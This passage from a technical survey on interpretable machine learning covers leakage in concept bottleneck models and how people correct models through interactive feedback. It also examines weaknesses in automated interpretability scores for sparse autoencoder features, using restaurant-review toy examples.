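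In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores that use small classifiers instead of mutual information. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), a classifier predicts each true concept from the predicted value of every other concept. The score compares its performance with that of a classifier given the true values, so correlations among real birds don't count as leakage. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) detects information spread across more entries. It first finds a concept's niche, the entries most closely tied to it, and then tests how well the entries outside the niche together predict the concept.

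Other measures come from research on disentanglement, the condition that each entry of a representation depends on only one property. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) applies one of these measures, DCI, to CBMs. DCI involves training a model, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from the learned ones. A learned concept gets a high score if it is useful for predicting only one true concept.

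PIDA, short for post-interventional disagreement, tests the same condition by changing the input. Suter and colleagues introduced it in 2019. In words, the formula is

PIDA = distance between (the entry's average value with its own property fixed) and (its average value with its own property fixed in the same way and other properties set to chosen values)

Entry C in the earlier example of concept alignment had a value of 4 for medium red objects and 6 for medium blue ones. If both colours are equally common, its average for medium objects is 5. Setting the colour to blue raises it to 6, so PIDA is 1, which shows that colour affects an entry meant for size. Entry B depended only on size, but its values were in a scrambled order. Its PIDA is 0, so the measure covers only the first of the two conditions for alignment. PIDA also requires control over each property of the input. This is easy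 with generated images, but changing only a bird's beak in an existing photograph requires editing the photograph.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 used CUB. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the dataset's annotations are less reliable than its popularity suggests.

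In the original dataset, one crowd worker annotated each photograph. Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 concepts to 112 and gave all photographs of a species the same annotations, decided by majority vote. They did this to remove errors, but the shared annotations also mark a leg colour as present when the legs are out of view and ignore differences between males and females. The original and species-wide annotations agree in only about 82 percent of cases, whereas the CBMs in the audit matched the species-wide annotations in about 95 percent. They could hardly do this by labelling only what is visible, so they must partly recognise the species and predict its typical features.

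Saralajew and colleagues then gave classifiers only the workers' annotations for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5 percent of the species, whereas common CBMs exceed 70 percent. The 37.5 percent is a reference point, not an upper limit, because the workers made mistakes and a network can detect shades of colour that yes-or-no annotations cannot express. The species-wide annotations, by contrast, identify the species perfectly, so Marcou and colleagues treat the same 112 concepts as complete.

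Some of the extra accuracy comes from information that users never see. Concept embedding models (CEMs) display a probability for each concept but pass a vector for each concept to the second stage. A CEM trained on the annotations of single photographs identified 67.5 percent of the species, while a linear classifier that received only the displayed probabilities identified 52.2 percent. For a standard CBM, the gap was only 1 percentage point.

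The displayed values also contain information about the species that has little to do with the named body part. With each concept computed from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels instead of the whole image, a classifier could recover the species from the concept values in 43 percent of cases, down from 72 percent. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8 to 90.4 percent. Adding the label error to the training raised species accuracy to 55 percent but reduced concept accuracy to 70.6 percent.

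Even with small patches, the model often predicted concepts from the wrong part of the image. With species-wide annotations, the patch that determined a concept was near the right body part for 80 percent of head concepts but only 18 percent of body concepts. The model often recognised the species from the head and inferred the other concepts from the species. With annotations of individual photographs, the figures were more balanced, at 59 and 46 percent.

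In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept referred to. The CEM's probability for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, although the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases. Someone who looked at a wing and corrected "red wing" would be changing a number that hardly depended on the wing. The researchers did not test interventions, so the audit doesn't show how often such corrections would do harm.

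### The dispute over missing concepts

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing it makes CBMs impractical, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can be accurate only if information about scales reaches the second stage some other way.

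He calls leakage benign under two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra information supplies everything about the label that the concepts omit. Localisation means that the model's information about a concept is in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error after all concepts have been set to their true values.

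Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. He compared a hybrid CBM, which had 500 additional unnamed entries, with an independently trained CBM that had only the 22 concepts. The hybrid identified 73.3 percent of the species, compared with 47.6 percent for the CBM without the extra entries. The two models predicted concepts about equally well, and the hybrid responded better to interventions. He also compared the five entries with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the hybrid was trained without the added term, an average of 2.0 were the same.

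This is good evidence that a model with leakage can still use its concepts and respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions. The five largest weights are a poor guide to the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, and most of the additional 26 points presumably comes from the unnamed entries. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the concepts cannot fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either if some concepts are missing. The second point is only partly right, because if the second stage receives only the concepts, they account for its prediction completely, even when the prediction is wrong.

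In October 2026, he and several colleagues published a correction to part of his argument. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that interventions can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. These conditions describe where the information is, but not how the second stage reacts when a person changes one part and leaves the rest alone.

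Suppose the complaints model has an unnamed entry with a weight of −3, which is 1 whenever "cold" refers to a person. For "The waiter was cold and the fish was raw", the model predicts 1 for all three concepts, though "cold food" should be 0. The score is −2 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 1, so the review correctly goes to the kitchen, because the unnamed entry cancels the mistake. If an employee then corrects "cold food" to 0, the unnamed entry still subtracts 3, so the score becomes −2 + 0 + 3 − 3 = −2 and the complaint about raw fish goes to the floor manager.

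Training on the case where every concept is correct does not prevent corrections from increasing the label error, since people usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, the average label error was lower after all 50 corrections than before the first, but in 91.2 percent of the orders it rose above its starting value at some point. A second training term, which penalises each correction that increases the label error, reduced that share to 51.4 percent and left label accuracy almost unchanged at about 78 percent.

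The problem is less serious than the figure of 91.2 percent suggests. That figure is the share of correction orders in which the error rose at least once, not the share of corrections that were harmful. The largest increase was small on average (0.0054, or 0.0004 with the second term), and the error measure can rise without any label changing. But these are averages over many photographs, so a small average can include a few serious mistakes. The orders were also random, whereas a person would probably start with the concepts that look wrong.

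The robot benchmark is another reason to be cautious about relying on leakage to replace missing concepts. Three of the models that Skirzyński and colleagues tested pass extra information to the second stage, so they could in principle have made up for the unlisted foot shapes. None of them beat the unrestricted network, even with perfect corrections. In the CEM, a probe could recover the shape of unlisted feet with 99 percent accuracy, but only if it was trained on robots with such feet. Probes trained on the listed shapes were right 30 to 90 percent of the time, so the information was present in a form that the second stage had not learned to use. Skirzyński and colleagues did not test a hybrid CBM with either of the new training terms.

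Marcou and colleagues change the unnamed entries along with the concepts. Their model learns how the two vary together, and when a person corrects a concept, it shifts each related unnamed entry. With one concept and one unnamed entry, the shift in the entry's expected value is

(covariance of the two ÷ variance of the concept) × change in the concept

If that ratio were 1 in the complaints model, changing "cold food" from 1 to 0 would also lower the unnamed entry from 1 to 0. The score would be −2 + 0 + 3 − 0 = 1, and the complaint about raw fish would still reach the kitchen. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models when concepts are missing and that interventions remain effective, but the employee still cannot read the unnamed entry or check whether it should have changed.

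## How a person's corrections change the model

An intervention in a concept bottleneck model corrects one prediction, but the model can make the same mistake on the next input. A lasting correction has to change what the model has learned. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what a person can point to: an entry in a list, a region of an image, a named concept, or only the final answer.

### Building a concept one code at a time

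Hospital records describe patients with thousands of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, whereas doctors think in terms of conditions such as anxiety. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, let a doctor build such conditions from the codes by answering yes or no. Each concept is a list of codes with a threshold:

c_i = 1 if (total count of the codes on list i) ≥ t_i, and 0 otherwise

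A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then predicts the label from the concepts. In one model, the label was whether a patient would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. The list for insomnia contained the diagnosis "other insomnia" and the drug trazodone. With a threshold of 1, a single trazodone prescription sets insomnia to 1 and adds the concept's weight, 0.704, to the weighted sum.

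The person starts each list with one code, and the system then repeats four steps:

1. For every code it has not yet proposed, the system makes a copy of the concept with that code added. It learns which copies best improve the prediction of the label, using a smooth curve in place of the hard threshold so that it can train with gradients.
2. It estimates how likely the person is to accept each code. A code gets a high estimate if it tends to appear in the same patients' records as codes the person has already accepted.
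3. From the codes that would improve the prediction most, it proposes the one the person is most likely to accept.
4. The person answers. After a yes, the code joins the list, and the system tries every threshold from 1 to 20, keeps the one that predicts best and retrains the regression. After a no, the list stays the same. Either answer improves the estimates in step 2.

Predictive gain alone would be a poor guide to what belongs in a concept. "Major depression" may help to predict psychiatric prescriptions, but adding it to the list for anxiety would change what the concept means without changing its name. The person keeps that information out by rejecting the addition. A reader can also follow the step from input to concept, a step that is opaque in most concept bottleneck models.

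### What a "no" costs

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on the records of 9,802 patients with depression and on Yelp reviews of 7,496 restaurants, where the label was a good or bad average rating. A program simulated the user by answering ten proposals per concept, accepting any code or word on a list prepared in advance. They compared the method with one in which the user labels examples of each concept, and with a topic model in which the user accepts or rejects words that define a theme. The table gives the percentages of labels and concepts that each method got correct. For each competing method, it shows the version with the higher concept accuracy on Yelp.

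| Method | Yelp labels | Yelp concepts | Patient labels | Patient concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to each proposal | 75.6 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 81.1 |
| Yes to every proposal | 85.4 | 75.9 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Labelling examples | 76.4 | 73.9 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| Topic model | 81.9 | 65.9 | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Neural network | 91.1 | – | 63.3 | – |
| Random forest | 93.5 | – | 67.0 | – |

The method had the most accurate concepts on both datasets, but the comparison favours it because the prepared concepts were lists of words or codes, the form this method learns. The competing methods had an advantage in predicting labels because they passed probabilities to the regression instead of ones and zeros.

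The method's readable model was 17.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting labels on Yelp than a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees, and 6.6 points less accurate on the patient records. The smaller loss still matters because the random forest was only 17 points more accurate on the patient records than guessing, which would be right half the time. The readable model lost more than a third of that gain.

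In the second row, the program accepted every proposal, which separates the effect of the person's answers from that of the model's form. On Yelp, label accuracy rose by almost 10 points and concept accuracy fell by about 5. On the patient records, label accuracy rose by 4 points and concept accuracy fell by 18. Much of the predictive power therefore came from words and codes that did not fit the concepts' names. The choice of concepts also matters. One of the three Yelp concepts was "mention of service", and its list includes "waiter". This concept has the same value whether the waiter was friendly or unfriendly, so it is a weak basis for predicting a rating.

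The only real user was a psychiatrist, who built three concepts in a video call. Most decisions were "almost instantaneous", but some codes were related to a concept but didn't clearly belong to it, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety or type II diabetes for overweight. The final list for overweight included two diabetes codes, so the model could count a slim patient with diabetes as overweight. Another psychiatrist might have rejected those codes. One interview shows that an expert can work with the system, but not how often experts would agree on a list or whether their lists would predict as well as the simulated user's.

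### Penalising the wrong reasons

Lage and Doshi-Velez's lists start out nearly empty, so a person can keep unwanted codes out. With an existing neural network, a person has to remove an association the network has already learned. Suppose an inexperienced cook worked on Tuesdays while a restaurant was collecting its training reviews. A classifier might learn to treat "Tuesday" as a sign of a complaint, and would still do so after the cook left.

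Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark parts of the input as irrelevant and penalise the network for depending on them. If A_nd is 1 where the person has marked input d of example n, and 0 elsewhere, training minimises

label error + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here x_nd is the value of the input, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and θ_i are the network's weights. The derivative measures how much the prediction changes with a tiny change in the input. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

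For a linear classifier with two classes, the expression in brackets reduces to w(1 − 2p), where w is the weight of the marked word and p is the predicted probability of a complaint. If "Tuesday" has a weight of 2 and p is 0.9, the expression equals −1.6, and the penalty is its square times λ₁, or 2.56λ₁. Halving the weight while other words keep p at 0.9 would cut the penalty to 0.64λ₁. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shifting weight from "Tuesday" to words such as "raw".

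Ross and colleagues chose a penalty that discourages the use of a marked input without forbidding it, because people's annotations can be imprecise. In one test, they placed a small grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network was right on 99.6 percent of the training images but only 55 percent of the test images, compared with 96 percent on test images without squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

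Another test measured how much annotation a correction needs. Two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the image's four corners had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Without corrections, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the data, made it switch to the other rule. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough.

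When nobody knows in advance which inputs are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train a network, mark the inputs it relies on most, and train another to rely on different ones. After a few rounds, an expert can compare the networks and choose the one whose predictions are based on sensible reasons. This is easier for the expert, who only has to recognise a good reason.

The method assumes that the derivative is a faithful explanation, but a derivative describes only tiny changes. For every training review, tiny changes to the input could have almost no effect on the network's prediction, even if removing "Tuesday" entirely would change it.

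### Correcting a model with new examples

CAIPI, the method that Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose, makes such larger changes directly. It also works with models that have no usable derivatives. The system chooses an unlabelled example, usually one on which the model is uncertain, and displays the predicted label with an explanation from LIME. The person's task depends on what is wrong:

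- If the label and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing.
- If the label is wrong, the person supplies the right one.
- If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.

In the last case, CAIPI turns the correction into training data. For each marked part, it makes c copies of the example, changes only that part and keeps the label. With c = 3, marking "Tuesday" in a review that complains about raw fish might add the same review with "Monday", "Thursday" and "Sunday", all labelled as complaints. After retraining, the model should rely less on "Tuesday" because the same complaint now appears with other days.

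Copies of this kind are safe only if the marked part is irrelevant. If someone marks "cold" as irrelevant in "The waiter was cold", a copy might read "The waiter was kind" and still carry the label "complaint". Unlike Ross and colleagues' penalty, these copies also require someone to decide what can replace the marked part, which is easy for days of the week but harder for part of an X-ray.

Because CAIPI relies on LIME, people may waste corrections on flaws in the explanation that the model doesn't have. CAIPI lets a person mark what the explanation wrongly includes but not what it leaves out, whereas EluciDebug let users add a missing word. Teso and Kersting warn that explanations from early in training can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse people, so they suggest showing none for the first few rounds.

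### Errors that no highlight can express

Suppose a class of images consists of scenes with a large cube, and every large cube in the training images is grey. A network may rely on the cube's colour instead of its size, but its explanation would highlight the cube in either case. If a person marks those pixels as irrelevant, the network loses the cube's size as well as its colour. As with the red sports car, highlighting shows which region the network uses but not which property of that region, so the person cannot correct the error by marking pixels.

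*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer et al., 2020) moves a person's feedback from pixels to concepts. One part of the model separates an image into objects and describes each by its properties, and another part predicts the class from those descriptions. For a grey cube, the explanation can then identify the entry "grey" rather than the whole cube, and the person can reject that entry. An added term in the training loss penalises reliance on it. A person can also correct many images at once with a rule such as "never use colour for this class", whereas with pixels they would have to mark a different region in each image.

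The researchers built a dataset with misleading regularities of this kind and named it CLEVR-Hans, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. They found that models with readable concepts can learn the wrong reasons too. Readable concepts do make it possible to state such an error.

Leakage can undermine these corrections too. If the value for "large" also carries some information about colour, the network can still use that information despite a penalty on "grey".

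### How many mistakes a reason can save

These experiments show that people's reasons can change a model, but not how much a reason is worth compared with a plain label. Theorists have studied this question with a protocol that Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, discriminative feature feedback:

1. A new example arrives.
2. The learner predicts a label and justifies it with an earlier example that had the same label.
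3. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks.

For instance, the learner labels an animal "horse" and points to an earlier horse. The teacher answers that the animal is a zebra because, unlike that horse, it has stripes.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) examines how many mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case. This number depends on the teacher class, the set of all combinations of labels and reasons that the teacher might use. The paper defines a dimension for every teacher class and proves that it equals the lowest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

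In one class, R rules with at most M conditions each determine the labels, and examples that no rule covers get a default label. The dimension is then at most R × M, the largest possible total number of conditions. If three rules with up to four conditions each determine where a restaurant sends its complaints, the best learner makes at most 12 mistakes, no matter how many reviews it labels.

Bar Oz and colleagues construct a class for which a learner given reasons as well as labels makes at most one mistake, while a learner given only labels can make an unlimited number. A simple example of the same effect is a diner who calls soup cold below an exact temperature that the learner doesn't know. Each label narrows the range in which that temperature can lie, but the next soup can always fall inside the remaining range, so the learner may never stop making mistakes. If the diner's limit is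 52.5 degrees and the diner explains that "unlike the other soup, this one is below 52.5 degrees", the learner needs no further corrections.

These guarantees require a teacher whose labels and reasons always fit the assumed class. Bar Oz and colleagues also examine teachers who make mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees only labels, a finite dimension guarantees that some learner can approach the error rate of the best rule in the class, even if no rule fits perfectly. With feature feedback, that guarantee holds for only some classes. Rich feedback that saves many mistakes with a reliable teacher can therefore offer less protection with an unreliable one.

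The protocol also presupposes readable features. "It has stripes" helps only if the learner can check for stripes in every later example.

### Correcting dense and readable representations

With a dense embedding, people can still correct a good deal, but only by way of inputs and outputs. Teso and colleagues sort the existing methods by what a person sees and what they can change, and the main kinds are these:

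| What the person sees | What the person can correct | Needs readable units inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction | The label | No |
| Training examples that support a prediction | Their labels, or whether they are really similar | No |
| Highlighted words or pixels | Which parts should not count | No |
| Concepts behind a prediction | Which concepts should not count, or what belongs to a concept | Yes |
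| Rules that summarise the model | The rules themselves | No, if a separate method extracts them |

A restaurant owner might notice that a search engine treats "The waiter was cold" and "The soup was cold" as near duplicates. With a dense embedding, the owner can mark the pair as dissimilar, and training then moves the two vectors apart by adjusting weights that also affect every other review. The network may learn to separate staff from food, or only to separate these two sentences, and the owner has to test many other pairs to find out. If the representation consists of answers to yes/no questions, the owner can look up which answers the two reviews share. The owner can then add a question about staff if there isn't one, or fix a wrong answer by giving that question's classifier more training examples, without changing the other questions.

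Labels and similarity judgements have the advantage that a person can give them without knowing the reason for them. Someone may feel that two reviews differ in tone without being able to name the difference. A readable representation can incorporate that correction only after someone names the difference.

Corrections also differ in how easily people can undo them. Kulesza and colleagues, who built EluciDebug, list reversible changes among their principles for such systems, along with always honouring feedback and showing users its effect. Removing a code from one of Lage and Doshi-Velez's lists takes a moment and a quick retraining of the regression. Undoing a set of counterexamples requires finding and deleting them, then retraining the whole model. Some methods for editing rules place the corrected rule on top of an unchanged model, so the correction is easy to reverse but the model doesn't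 learn from it. According to Teso and colleagues, no general method satisfies all of the principles.

Editable representations suit recommender systems because only the users know what they like. If a system lists the features it has inferred from their past choices, users can notice a wrong or outdated assumption. Radlinski and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the system describe each user in plain sentences, which the user can read and edit, instead of in an embedding. Someone who has stopped eating meat could then change one sentence rather than rate dozens of vegetarian restaurants. The edit has its full effect only if the recommendations depend on the text alone. If the system also keeps an embedding of past clicks, it may still recommend steakhouses, much as the unnamed entries of a hybrid concept bottleneck model can override a corrected concept.

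### How well people give corrections

All of these methods rely on people to notice what is wrong and to describe it correctly. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the order in which people see a model's errors makes their corrections worse. Across two experiments, 713 participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could control every error.

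In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, 60 percent of which had a correct face box. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. The boxes that participants confirmed or moved covered on average 75 to 76 percent of the true face area in all three groups. Image difficulty had a much larger effect, with average coverage of 88 percent for easy images and 62 percent for hard ones.

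Only one order effect appeared, and it was small. On hard images with a misplaced box, participants who had met most errors early agreed with the box slightly less (an overlap of 0.19, compared with 0.24 in the other groups). In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. Average coverage in the second session was 78 percent whether the model had been good or bad in the first.

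The order of the errors is therefore a minor concern, at least for this task. But the participants also had help that users of a real system would not always have, since every image contained exactly one face and they knew what to look for. Pesenti and colleagues leave concept-level explanations to future work. Those call for a different kind of judgement from finding a face, such as deciding whether diabetes belongs under "overweight".

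People can misjudge whether their corrections have helped. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments in which the updates were simulated and the system was right 80 percent of the time in every round. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. On average, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first.

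In the other two experiments, 144 crowd workers and 94 students checked whether a system had recognised passages from history and computer science textbooks. One group in each also corrected the list of five words that had influenced the result most. This time, participants thought the system had become more accurate, whereas participants in the earlier task thought it had become less accurate. Its accuracy had stayed constant in both tasks. Anyone who retrains a model with people's corrections should measure the effect on separate test data rather than ask those people whether the model has improved.

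It is less clear whether giving corrections lowers trust. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in the task with an objectively right answer. In the face experiment, neither difference between the two kinds of feedback was statistically significant, though the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). Participants who corrected boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed. The abstract's stronger claim comes from the team's 2020 study, which also supplied data for two of the four groups in the new experiment.

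The researchers suggest that correcting plain errors makes those errors more memorable, whereas choosing relevant words feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in material, length and the type of explanation. To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary only how subjective the feedback is. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite a study in which people who could adjust the weights of a citation recommender judged the same recommendations to be more relevant, so control can evidently improve people's opinion of a system even when its output stays the same.

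In both of these studies, the corrections did not change the system. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that did use them. Twenty experienced football players wore headsets and acted out a tactic among virtual players while explaining it aloud. A language model turned the recording into a program, which participants saw as a diagram of actions and conditions, such as "wait until you have the ball". They could select parts of the diagram or pause a simulated run, say what was wrong, and have the language model repair the program.

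Most participants gave one round of feedback. Two measures compared the programs before and after:

| Measure | Average before feedback | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: share of the participant's own diagram that the program's diagram contained | 77% | +17 points | 0.03 |
| Correctness: participant's score for simulated runs | 70% | +7 points | 0.10 |

The changes are averages over 12 participants for completeness and 18 for correctness. The improvement in correctness was not statistically significant, and 7 of the 20 participants improved on neither measure. Some of the gain may not come from the corrections, because participants scored the programs themselves and no comparison group had its programs regenerated without feedback.

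The failures show where a correction can get lost even when the representation is readable. Four of the seven programs got stuck because a condition never became true, and the system did not tell the participant which condition. In two cases, the language model repaired the program without the original recording and deleted parts the participant wanted to keep. One participant ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the language model cut the program short. Two others could say that they wanted the player to run in a curve, and the system could record it, but the program had no function for a curved run.

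## Automated scores of interpretability and their errors

A sparse autoencoder can have far more features than people can check. Checking the 61,521 labelled features that Jiang and colleagues used would take a person over 1,000 hours at a minute each. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models for both the labelling and the checking. They developed the procedure for single neurons, and others, including O'Neill and colleagues, have since used versions of it for sparse autoencoder features. One model, the explainer, writes a label based on texts that activate the feature. A second model, the scorer, receives the label and some new texts and predicts where the feature is active. Comparing these predictions with the feature's actual values gives an automated interpretability score.

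### Simulation and detection scoring

In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts a value for every token. The score is the correlation between the true values a and the predicted values s, over all tokens of all passages together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. In this invented example, a feature responds to unfriendly staff, and the test consists of two short passages, "waiter was cold" and "soup was cold":

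| | waiter | was | cold | soup | was | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label "unfriendly staff" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label "the word 'cold'" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each row has an average of 1. The first label scores 12 ÷ √(20 × 12) = 0.77 and the second 9 ÷ √(20 × 12) = 0.58. The second label is wrong about the soup but still scores fairly high because it is right about most of the other words. Doubling all the predictions would change neither score, so the scorer only has to get the pattern right.

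Predicting every token is expensive. In detection scoring, the scorer reads whole passages and answers whether each one contains a token that activates the feature. A common way to score the answers is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages with a "yes" + share of inactive passages with a "no")

Suppose the feature is active in 4 of 20 passages, and the scorer answers "yes" for 3 of these 4 and for 2 of the other 16. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.75 + 0.875) = 0.81. A scorer that always answered "no" would be right on 80 percent of the passages but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

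### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on what a model has learned (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They compared trained Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights. One version was the model before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the matrices that turn words into vectors and back. They trained sparse autoencoders on all versions and used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

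The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model. The gap between the two versions' scores was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of single-layer transformers also found that scores could be used to distinguish trained from random networks.

Scores fell almost to chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. This suggests that the other random versions scored so well because a word in them starts with the same vector wherever it appears, so a feature can respond to that word without any training. One feature from the untrained model with 6.9 billion parameters was most active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or sports shoes. A scorer with an accurate label can easily predict when such a feature is active.

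Random layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. Suppose an input x is the sum of a few directions from a matrix D, in the proportions given by a sparse list z, so that x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

This is again a sum of a few directions, in the same proportions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can make their inputs sparser. They do not settle which effect explains the results for transformers.

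Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores had missed by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to only one token, and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, while the features of random models mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and also had labels that predicted their activation well. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing.

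### Answering without the label

Test items can also contain clues that reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes sparse autoencoder features and their scores.

Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation was on the ninth token in 91 percent of cases. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the labels.

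The website does not store the positions of the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in inactive passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not a clear lead. But a rule that only counts marks, and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969. Inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marks and activating passages 1.9.

In OpenAI's older simulation test, the clue is different: the order of the passages. For each neuron of GPT-2 XL, the published data list the five passages with the highest activations first. Chen's rule predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token. On a sample of 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which was given the neurons' labels.

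In the toy example, predicting 1 for every word of "waiter was cold" and 0 for every word of "soup was cold" gives a correlation of 0.55, almost as high as the correlation for the label "the word 'cold'". A scorer therefore gets credit for identifying which passages are active, even if it cannot identify which words are responsible. Chen splits the correlation into a part between passages and a part within them. The label "unfriendly staff" has a correlation of 0.77, half of which comes from telling the two passages apart and half from telling the words of "waiter was cold" apart.

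The result shows that a correlation of 0.160 on this test is weak evidence that a label describes which words activate a neuron. GPT-4 may still have used the labels. It could not have used Chen's rule because it did not see the order of the passages, and Chen devised the rule after looking at the data.

It is less clear whether such clues have led researchers to wrong conclusions. Chen had a commercial model, Jev, score 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on new passages cut at random points. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the new passages were also longer and included more random text. The features ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73). Chen's results therefore give more reason to doubt the level of a score than to doubt comparisons between features on the same data.

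### Texts that a feature misses

A detection test with no such clues can still fail to reveal a feature's failures. Its active passages are all texts that activated the feature, so a complaint that did not activate it can appear only among the inactive passages, and a random draw will rarely include one. If 1 text in 1,000 is a complaint about staff and half of these do not activate the feature, only about 1 in 200 tests with ten random inactive passages would include such a complaint.

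Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature responds to new texts that resemble its activating examples. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They left the feature's label out of the prompt because a bad label might lead to texts that don't activate the feature, making it look less reliable than it is. In early trials, including labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

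One study examined an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) responded to at most half of the similar texts, and 23 (2 percent) to at most a fifth. A restaurant owner who used a feature from the first group to count complaints would miss about half of them or more, even though the feature scored at least 0.9.

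These shares may not hold for the whole autoencoder. The team excluded features that had too few activating examples or that often stopped responding when the examples were shorter. This removed 79 percent of the 10,000 sampled features, and the remaining ones were probably simpler.

Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations. To check this, annotators judged 62 of its texts that had failed to activate the intended feature, mixed with real activating examples and unrelated texts. Without knowing which was which, they rated 79 percent of the 62 texts as indistinguishable from activating examples, close to the 83 percent for real ones. They rated one as unrelated.

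Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, so developers who add features to get more specific labels may get features that miss more of the texts their labels describe.

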